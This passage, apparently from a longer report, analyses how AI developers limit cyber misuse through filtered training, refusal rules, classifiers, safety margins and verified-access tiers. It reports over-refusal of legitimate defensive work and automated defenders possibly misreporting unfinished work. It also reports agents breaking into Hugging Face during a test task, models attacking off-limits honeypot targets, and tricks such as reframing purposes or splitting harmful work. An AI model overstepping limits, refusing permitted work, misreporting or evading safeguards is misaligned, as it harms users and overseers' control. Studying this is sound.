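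Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the news agency Reuters. It also said, according to Maier, that K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results are roughly consistent with the first statement. But the frontier includes closed models, whose developers can block requests and suspend accounts, so a model can be behind that frontier and still give attackers something they didn't have. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

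Thinking Machines, another developer of open-weight models, uses a different comparison. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it mainly considers whether a release would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose, and it treats staying behind the frontier of dangerous capability as important but not sufficient. The added-risk test seems better because it is about what attackers gain from the release, and K3.1 Pro would have had more trouble passing it.

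### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried something similar with a closed model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber skills. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

The ten-point gap does not isolate the effect of the reduction, because Mythos Preview is a stronger model in general and would probably have scored higher anyway. CyberGym is also a poor test of the reduction because it only counts crashes, so a training method that removed exploit development but left vulnerability discovery intact might hardly change the score.

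The older Opus 4.6 is closer to a fair comparison. It beat Opus 4.7 on ExploitGym, possibly because training successfully reduced the newer model's offensive skill. But Opus 4.7 often stopped early on that test. If the training mainly made the model quicker to give up, the skill may still be there, and better prompting or a little fine-tuning might bring it out. The early stopping could also be unrelated to the reduction. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained identically except for the reduction would resolve much of this uncertainty.

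### From medicine and biology to code

The results from medicine and biology are encouraging, but the same methods will probably work less well for code. Medical knowledge consists largely of facts, such as which drug treats which disease, and a model that never reads them has little chance of working them out. Writing an exploit depends more on reasoning about what a program will do. A model that has read plenty of ordinary code and knows how computers store data may be able to derive much of the rest, especially if it can run the program and check the results. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude Opus 5 became good at writing exploits without deliberate security training.

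Rathi and Radford mainly measured how well models predict text, while Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. An agent that does badly on such questions can still look up the answers if it has internet access, or find them by trial and error. The models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest one Rathi and Radford trained. They found that filtering works better on larger models, which is a reason for optimism, but they did not test it on agents with tools and long reinforcement learning.

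Exploit code is also harder to label, because a classifier can recognise the name of a disease, but code that triggers a flaw may look just like a regression test. The experts in Saebo and colleagues' study often disagreed about how close a proof of concept was to an exploit, and a filter would have to make similar judgements about an enormous amount of text. This favours selective gradient masking, which copes better with wrong labels. But it can only delete what the model stored in the reserved parameters, and if exploit skill develops from ordinary programming skill, much of it will be stored elsewhere.

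Some exploit skill probably depends on factual knowledge. Getting past V8's sandbox, for example, takes specialised knowledge that few programmers need, and filtering might remove it with little harm to ordinary coding skill. A developer could test this by training a small coding model with and without security text and running both versions on ExploitBench, whose separate tiers would show the stage at which the filtered model failed.

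### What defenders lose

Penetration testers and software maintainers use the skills that filtering removes. A company that hosts its own model can keep a full version for approved defenders, as OpenAI does with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. But if a developer publishes a single set of weights, defenders get the same reduced model as everyone else.

Moonshot replies with its general case for open weights, that they help more organisations secure their own software. Maier adds that the company wants the capability to spread gradually. This is a reasonable defence of publishing weights, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to filtering. If small organisations benefit from a model's security skills, they benefit less when Moonshot removes some of those skills.

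The two positions are compatible if filtering mainly reduces exploit development and leaves discovery and repair intact. The volunteer who maintains Bookdesk needs to find the missing length check and add it, and rarely needs an exploit that takes over a library's computer. K3.1 Pro's high scores on the outside security tests suggest much of its useful skill survived. But a model that can't exploit a suspected flaw is worse at confirming the flaw is real, so the volunteer may have to sort through more false alarms.

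The volunteer will probably use the model as released, while a determined attacker can try to train the missing skill back in. Filtering could therefore hurt defenders more than attackers, although neither group would notice much difference if the drop were as small as the one Moonshot measured.

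## Telling defensive requests from offensive ones

A developer that leaves exploit skill in a model has to decide which requests the model will carry out. The volunteer who maintains Bookdesk, the county's penetration tester and a thief who wants readers' addresses may all ask about the same missing check. A rule for sorting their requests could be based on the topic, the output requested (an explanation, a proof of concept or a finished exploit), the target, the stated purpose or the authorisation. All five are informative, but a rule based on any one of them would misclassify some ordinary cases.

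### Topic

The crudest rule is to refuse every request about hacking, but this denies help to the people who clean up after attacks. If a librarian installs a fake Bookdesk update that scrambles the loan records, the county's technician has to ask how the malicious program works, in much the same words as someone who wants to write one.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT‑4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others.

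Both figures are probably too high, because a program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, including "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. In a sample of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. The difference between requests with and without attack vocabulary is more trustworthy than either figure, although the requests with that vocabulary may also have asked for riskier things.

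Replacing suspicious words might not help defenders avoid many refusals. Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning and scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the listed words and any mention of authorisation scored only 0.572. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, as defenders' requests often do.

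A rule based on topic also misses harmful requests that never mention security. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that reads like routine maintenance of a hospital's backup power, except that one line delays the switch to emergency power. The paper rates the risk as very high because people could die.

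More detailed lists of topics have a similar problem. Linder and colleagues compare a request to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer with a request to do the same on network equipment. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both under the same heading. But Windows administrators set programs to start automatically quite often, while few people have a legitimate reason to do so on network equipment, where an intruder is also harder to detect.

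### Artefact

A rule based on the artefact might let a model explain flaws but not write proofs of concept or exploits. Saebo and colleagues offer a way to test such a rule. They turned each of their 430 tasks into three requests: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. They counted all the explanations as safe, along with the 157 proofs of concept in the lower half of their experts' scale. They counted the other 273 proofs of concept and all the exploits as risky.

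A model following the artefact rule would answer 430 of the 587 safe requests, or 73%, and refuse all 703 risky ones. GPT‑6 Astra behaved almost exactly like this, answering 72.4% of the safe requests and none of the risky ones.

The rule gives the wrong result twice in Bookdesk. It would block a request to produce the librarian's catalogue file, which only causes a crash, but allow an explanation of the reader-number flaw, even though anyone who knows that Bookdesk never checks whose record they are requesting can read a neighbour's loans.

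Judging each proof of concept by its danger would be better, but the two closed models that answered some of these requests were bad at it. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk proofs of concept (93.0%) than of the higher-risk ones (75.8%). GPT‑5.6 Terra refused more of the higher-risk ones, but only 13%, compared with 4% of the lower-risk ones.

### Target

A rule of helping people attack their own test copies but not other people's systems can help a thief and hinder a defender. A thief can install Bookdesk on his own laptop, develop the exploit there and then use it on the library. The county's tester has permission to attack the working server and needs to do so. The model may be given only a network address, which is poor evidence of who owns the machine or what they have agreed to.

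Anthropic uses a related distinction for Claude Opus 5, based on the form of the software. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but its classifiers block it from doing so in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. A program's developers have its source code, while an attacker often has only the binary.

Access to source code is a sensible clue that a request is defensive, but it can mislead in both directions. A county that wants to check a purchased program before installing it may have only the binary, in which case Opus 5 refuses to help. An attacker targeting open-source software can simply download the source code. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the distinction favours developers who share only compiled binaries. Presumably this is because outsiders can't use Opus 5 to search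 those programs for flaws, but can use it on open-source ones.

### Stated purpose

Users can claim any purpose. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests to collect files that probably held passwords and then erase the logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but all three models refused one version and carried out the other.

Saebo and colleagues tested this more systematically on 50 tasks. They added an introduction saying that the user was a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester or a researcher testing AI models. Three of the five models barely changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious, answering 53.4% of the safe requests without an introduction and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. GPT‑5.6 Terra became less cautious, refusing 54.5% of the risky requests without an introduction and between 20.8% and 50.6% with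 one. Neither model became better at telling safe requests from risky ones.

### Authorisation

Authorisation is the main difference between a penetration tester and a thief, but a model's only evidence of it is usually the user's claim. Accepting every claim lets attackers get help by lying, while treating claims as suspicious makes honest testers less likely to get help if they mention their contracts.

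Campbell and colleagues found that models refused requests more often when the request included a sign of permission. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of permission, compared with 11.6% of requests that did not. Among requests that contained attack vocabulary, the rates were 50.0% and 28.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that claiming permission marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

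Students may have been more likely to mention permission when their request sounded bad, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission and tried again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claims themselves led to refusals. But the researchers describe rewriting requests that a model had refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without any changes.

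Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts users' unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

Even real authorisation doesn't settle every case. A researcher studying a copy of Bookdesk on her own laptop may not have a contract or need one, while a tester with a valid contract can stray onto a server the contract doesn't cover. Verified access can help, but most people who ask a model about security don't have it.

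### Anthropic's four categories

None of these criteria works alone, so a developer can instead ask whether attackers or defenders gain more when a model answers a given kind of request. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing or improving malware, evading security software, removing stolen data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
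| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, escaping from virtual machines, security assessments of industrial or financial systems, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until there are better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing cryptographic protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
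| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, and treat any block as a likely mistake |

Anthropic says that all security capabilities are dual use to some extent. It prohibits work that offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. For example, it prohibits evading security software, which penetration testers regularly practise, because evasion can do great harm and is common in real attacks. Exploit development can also do great harm, but it falls into the next category because it is part of many security professionals' daily work.

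The classifiers don't cover some related subjects, including game cheats, most fraud, and web scraping, which led to the teenager's arrest in Nova Scotia. Separate classifiers cover some of these subjects, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

#### A thousand identical requests

Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exploit for Bookdesk's title flaw in exactly the same words, and 20 of them are attackers. A rule based only on the text can't distinguish the attackers from the others, however sophisticated it is. Allowing every request would let 20 attackers through, while blocking every request would turn away 980 people with legitimate reasons. Blocking half of the requests at random would still let about 10 attackers through and turn away about 490 legitimate users.

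Whether to block then depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of requests that come from attackers, H the average harm from helping an attacker, and B the average benefit of helping anyone else. Blocking is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If 2% of the people making a request are attackers, blocking it is better when helping one attacker does more than 49 times as much harm as helping one legitimate user does good. A request for ransomware should easily meet that threshold and be blocked, because it has almost no legitimate benefit. A request to debug a loans page should be allowed, because an attacker could do very little harm with the help. Exploit development is hard to judge because the potential harm and benefit are both large, and nobody has good estimates of either.

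H and B should count only the difference the model makes. If an attacker could get the same exploit from another tool in a minute, H is small, which is why Anthropic is more relaxed about flaws that widely available models can already find. But B shrinks too, because defenders can also use those tools.

Linder and colleagues offer a more detailed way to estimate a request's value to attackers and defenders. Their experts rate its technical content and ignore its stated purpose. Three ratings describe what an attacker might gain: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, and how much expertise it takes. Two more describe the value to defenders: how much the answer would improve security and how often legitimate users make such requests. Expertise also counts on the defensive side, because the answer may let a less skilled defender do advanced work.

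A developer can turn these ratings into a policy. The strictest example from Linder and colleagues allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The ratings are subjective, however. The experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks required, and their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request depended on where they had worked. Attackers can also split harmful work into parts that look harmless on their own, so Linder and colleagues want developers to assess a user's requests together as well as individually.

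### Hard cases

Anthropic reasons that attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or patches, so it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. It is more willing to let the model help find vulnerabilities, because security professionals have long believed that finding and disclosing flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The rule hardly affects the maintainer of Bookdesk, who can fix the title flaw without an exploit. It is a bigger problem for the penetration tester, since an exploit may be the only convincing way to show the county that its server is in danger.

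Under Anthropic's scheme, analysing malware is benign, but debugging or modifying it is prohibited. The county's technician might paste in part of the fake Bookdesk update and ask why it skips some files, hoping to save the rest of the loan records. The criminal might ask the same question because he wants the program to stop skipping them. A classifier could probably recognise his follow-up request for a version that scrambles every file, but an honest answer to the first question would already have told him what was wrong.

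Checking a patch is another difficult case, because the most direct test is to try the attack again. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for a working exploit for a published flaw, to confirm that a fix works. Ordinary GPT‑5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether the installed version is affected. For a user with verified access, GPT‑5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server, then ran the exploit against the server. It declined to attack a live address, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which required stronger verification, carried out the attack.

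A version check is enough for many organisations, and it gives an attacker little help. But it can't show that the fix works. If Bookdesk's new length check covers titles but not authors' names, every library with the latest version will pass the version check and still be vulnerable.

#### Flaws that other models miss

Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Which vulnerabilities those are changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. Finding it just before then would have been enormously valuable to an attacker, but a model that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner now detects it.

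The rule is hard to apply because a request to check a file for vulnerabilities looks the same whether the file contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none. The difference may be detectable only once the model answers. The rule also withholds the findings that defenders could not get elsewhere. If only Fable could spot a certain flaw in Bookdesk, the maintainer could not find it by using another public model. The best argument for the rule is that fixes take time to install, so a sudden supply of newly found flaws could help attackers before defenders catch up.

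Anthropic quickly relaxed this position. In July 2026 it let everyone use Opus 5 to find vulnerabilities in source code, although Opus 5 had been almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding them in the company's own tests. Anthropic argued that the change would help people write more secure code.

### The safety margin

A classifier can't be certain whether a request is harmful, so its developer chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. With a wide margin, only requests that look clearly safe get through, so the classifier catches more harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. The margin also makes the classifier harder to trick, because a small success may only unblock the harmless requests inside the margin.

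Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch to make the model's other abilities widely available. After the June 2026 export-control order, the company added a classifier aimed at one reported way around the safeguards, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging.

#### Why most blocks are mistakes

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless requests for each malicious one.

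Precision is the share of blocked requests that really are malicious:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is the share of malicious requests the classifier catches, f is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and p is the share of all requests that are malicious. In this example the precision is 95 / 5,090, or about 1.9%. Catching every malicious request would raise the precision only to 2.0%, while cutting f from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

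If the developer widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but also blocks 20% of harmless ones, it stops 4 more malicious requests and 14,985 more harmless ones. That is about 3,700 harmless requests for each extra malicious one. This could still be worthwhile if the harm prevented is severe enough. Wrongly blocking a request is also less of a problem when a weaker model answers instead, as Opus 4.8 does for Fable's users.

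These invented numbers help explain why Anthropic filters in two stages. On Opus 5, a simple detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, and the decision to block depends on both verdicts. If a second check had the same error rates as the first but made its errors independently, about 250 harmless requests and 90 malicious ones would remain blocked, or fewer than three harmless requests for each malicious one. Real checks tend to make mistakes on the same confusing requests, so the improvement would be smaller.

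Unlike the problem of the thousand identical requests, this one gets easier as classifiers improve, because many malicious requests differ from harmless ones in ways a classifier could learn.

Safeguards that block a task later can use more evidence about what the user wants, but they may act after the damage is done. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, GPT‑6 Astra's safeguards stopped almost all of its refused tasks immediately, while Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a block. In 12 runs that ended in a refusal, Opus 4.8 or GPT‑5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files.

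### What wrong refusals cost defenders

In the cyber defence competition, the models most often refused to help students with some of their most urgent work. According to Campbell and colleagues, the models refused 43.8% of requests about tightening a system's settings, 34.3% about analysing malware and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about analysing logs. Anthropic now lists all four kinds of work as benign. Across all tasks, the refusal rate was 12.2%, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The automatic count inflates these figures too.

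A person whose request is refused can reword it or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders, which might be refused in the middle of an attack and leave a system exposed while reporting that the work is finished.

Saebo and colleagues show that the problem persisted in late 2026. Five of the seven closed models they tested refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Opus 5.5 refused the most. It answered only about 221 of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, the most clearly defensive work in the test. Across the closed models, 99.5% of refusals came from the companies' filters or an automatic switch to another model. The benchmark's requests all concern vulnerable software, though, so an ordinary programmer would see far fewer refusals. Saebo and colleagues also counted a switch to a weaker model as a refusal,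 though that model might still give a useful answer.

The three open-weight models in the test each refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests. On the tasks with checkable answers, they succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe requests, more than any closed model, and at 59% to 64% of the risky ones. They are therefore a good alternative for defenders who are tired of refusals, but also for attackers. Saebo and colleagues recount that Hugging Face switched to open-weight models in July 2026, when leading models refused critical defensive work while the company was responding to an intrusion.

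Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, which SecurityWeek also reported, seems much milder, with the classifiers interrupting at most 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US read this as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and said that legitimate security requests had triggered the safeguards far more often in testing. Even routine terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a published vulnerability, frequently triggered them.

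The two accounts are compatible because the 5% covers all users' sessions, including those unrelated to security. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall figure would still be under 5%. Anthropic called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal", according to SC Media.

### Looser classifiers

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it said it expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5. On FrontierBench, a test that includes software engineering, thezvi cites a drop in the classifiers' trigger rate from 42% to 5%.

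Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the classifiers still catch harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as large a share of Anthropic's harmful examples as Fable 5's did. To measure how often the classifiers wrongly blocked defensive requests, Anthropic took security-related conversations with older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's. But the AI model sorted the conversations by their text alone, so it would also have counted an attacker's well-disguised request as defensive.

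Claude Fable 5.2 reduced blocks further in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than on Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the reduction came from the safety margin. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so the county's tester can't use it to write an exploit for the library's server.

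## Deciding by who is asking

When 1,000 people ask for a Bookdesk exploit in the same words, no classifier can pick out the 20 attackers. A developer that knows who is asking has a better chance. Suppose it checks identities and employers, then approves 500 of the 980 legitimate users and, by mistake, one attacker. Before the checks, blocking a request made sense only if helping one attacker did more than 49 times as much harm as helping one legitimate user did good. The checks raise that threshold to 500 times for approved users and lower it to about 25 for the other 499 people, 19 of whom are attackers. This strengthens the case for helping approved users, but also for blocking everyone else, including 480 people with good reasons to ask.

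A passport or company registration can help verify who is asking in a way that the wording of a request cannot. Evidence of authorisation is harder to get. In May 2026, OpenAI said that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Identity documents help only with the first. For the other two, AI companies still rely mostly on users' promises, though a named firm's promise is more credible than an anonymous one because the firm has something to lose by breaking it.

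Developers turned to verified access partly because they did not trust their other safeguards. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that, as far as the company knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to make a model like Claude Mythos Preview available to everyone. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available soon afterwards, but with classifiers that also block a lot of legitimate security work. Verified access is for people whose work the classifiers block.

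### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general-purpose models without the outside filters on security requests. It is meant for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security and covers penetration testing and exploit development.

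Red needs its own models because OpenAI can switch off a filter outside the model for one account, but can't do the same for a refusal that comes from training. The newest Red model is GPT‑6 Cyber, a version of GPT‑6 Astra. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), OpenAI released it to selected Red customers on 5 November and planned to offer it to the rest within weeks. OpenAI was also extending early access to Astra, through Blue, to more organisations and to individual researchers.

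Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Someone with an ordinary account on a machine could use these exploits to take full control of it. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on security work.

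OpenAI checks Daybreak users' identities, monitors what they do and has them sign legal attestations about their work. Since 1 September, it has required individual users to have a hardware security key, a small device they need to sign in. Customers who connect their own software to GPT‑6 Cyber must by default do so from an approved network. In its June rules, OpenAI limited users to systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, and said buying a contract would not guarantee access to its specialised model. Those rules also barred customers from using their access to serve clients. Axios reported that by August OpenAI was letting companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products and client work.

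### What the completion test measures

OpenAI compared the tiers by measuring how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

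These figures measure willingness, because OpenAI counted how often a model responded to a request. An exploit that didn't work could presumably count as much as one that did. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's results were much less lopsided on tests of working exploits, and it did worse than Sol on ExploitBench.

The first two rows differ only in the outside filters. Sol would complete 15 of every 1,000 requests with the filters on and 20 with them off, when it would still refuse the other 980. The refusals trained into Sol are therefore enough to stop almost all requests like these. The filters might be enough too, since they may block nearly the same requests, but we can't tell from this test because OpenAI did not run them with a model that would comply with the requests.

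GPT‑5.5 showed the opposite pattern on ExploitGym, where nearly all the protection came from the filters. The models were different, but the difference in requests probably matters more. ExploitGym's tasks involve isolated copies of programs, whereas OpenAI says that Sol refuses work such as penetration testing of live systems even without the filters. A developer that relied on only one of the two safeguards could therefore be well protected against some requests but poorly against others.

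Blue hardly helps customers with this kind of work. Even GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI at first trained mainly to be more permissive, left more than two-fifths of the requests undone, and security researchers complained. OpenAI designed the test to show how much less its new model refuses, so it may have chosen requests on which the tiers differ most.

A 95% completion rate is good if the person asking has permission. The test can't show whether GPT‑5.6‑Cyber would refuse a criminal using an approved account. Because the model completes so many requests, stopping such a criminal depends mostly on identity checks and monitoring.

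### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic used to run two programmes for defenders. Project Glasswing gave Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, published on 6 October 2026, describes the three tiers that replaced that arrangement, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

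| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

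The volunteer who maintains Bookdesk could apply for Defense Access as an individual. She would need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of her security work, and Anthropic might ask for a live selfie.

The penetration testing firm that the county hired must meet more requirements. To get Red Team Access, it must show evidence such as a recognised testing accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. A small firm with neither can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. The firm then needs a second approval before it can use the model on the county's behalf. Usually, the county would receive only a finished report reviewed by the firm's staff and could not give the model instructions.

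Anthropic doesn't say why individuals can get only the lowest tier, but its security requirements suggest a reason. Applicants for Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks, control their employees' devices and restrict which outside networks those devices can reach. These precautions protect a company against a bad employee. A researcher working alone has no employer to vet her or notice if she misuses the model. The rule may change, since Anthropic says it applies "at this time". OpenAI opened both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals in August.

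Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", which leaves it unclear whether the government can veto an applicant. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems of this kind and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most operators of critical infrastructure to the lowest tier. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier without a new review for current models.

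Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and anything the user says is malicious, though that last rule will catch only attackers careless enough to state their intent.

### Who gets left out

In the blog post *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026), a university teacher, objects that screening by identity protects companies that can afford to comply, while the open-source projects they depend on lack comparable budgets. Independent maintainers then have to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code.

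The objection is weaker against the lowest tiers than it was in the spring, when only selected organisations could get Mythos. Bookdesk's volunteer can now get a Mythos model by paying for a subscription and waiting, Anthropic hopes, two days. The objection is still serious for someone who works alone and needs to develop exploits, because Anthropic's Red Team tier is closed to her however good her record is.

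AI companies can also give people the results of a model's work without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Someone who receives only a suggested patch can't ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and in October it began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026).

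For the volunteer, a free scan with a proposed fix might even be better than access to Mythos, since she would not have to learn how to run a search. It would be less useful to an independent researcher who wants to study someone else's software or investigate a kind of flaw the scanner wasn't built to look for.

Researchers in poorer countries face additional barriers. Yenişafak English's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June. That is a wide reach for a two-month-old programme, but a small share of the world's countries. An October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or force the applicant to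 hand over access. These concerns are reasonable, but they count against a hospital's security team in a country with an overbearing government, even if the team itself is trustworthy.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad. The money makes access more affordable but probably doesn't change who is eligible. Figures on who applied from each country and who was turned down would show how large the eligibility problem is.

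### Who decides who counts as a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Axios pointed out that selective access lets the AI companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

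Another conflict of interest is that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security products, so they may be judging applications from competitors.

Anthropic's published criteria improve on lobbying. A testing firm can see which accreditations count, and if Anthropic turns it down, it can apply again after seven days. But other criteria leave much to judgement. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour a large vendor over a small one with an equally honest purpose. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

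An independent body could make these decisions instead, and hear appeals. It would probably be slower, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews already take longer than their two-week target because of demand. Handing the job to a government would replace the commercial conflict of interest with a political one, since governments also attack computer systems and have views about which foreign organisations should be able to do so.

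### Stolen accounts and verified users who do harm

A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because its owner has already passed the checks. A thief might send the county's penetration tester a link to a fake login page. If the tester enters his password and a code from his phone, the thief can immediately use both on the real page. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the genuine site.

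Anthropic requires this kind of protection, known as phishing-resistant authentication, in its two higher tiers, and will extend it to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Until then, Defense Access also permits API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, if they expire within seven days, so a thief who copied one could use it for at most a week. These measures help little if a thief takes over the tester's computer while he is signed in, which is presumably one reason Anthropic wants companies in the higher tiers to control their staff's devices.

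Verified users can also misuse the model themselves. The tester could finish the county's job and then try the same exploit on a neighbouring county. To a monitor reading his requests, the unauthorised attack would look like the authorised one. But Anthropic would know his name and employer, and could ask the firm for a contract covering the second county. This check depends on records of what users did, and Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data. It makes an exception for some organisations that already have an exemption, and misuse there would be harder to investigate.

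OpenAI accepts that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means the model does something its user never wanted, which checking the user's identity does not prevent. Vetting customers would not have stopped the July incident Riley recounts, in which AI agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task the company had set them.

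OpenAI then built a test, ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives a model a difficult target surrounded by easier ones that are off limits. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of runs. GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope researchers set, did so in 0.07%. OpenAI saw no violations when it added safety instructions. This is a large improvement, but the test resembles the incident that inspired it, and a model could still stray in ways nobody has thought to test. A model that respects limits also offers little protection if a dishonest user sets them too wide.

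### Models that anyone can download

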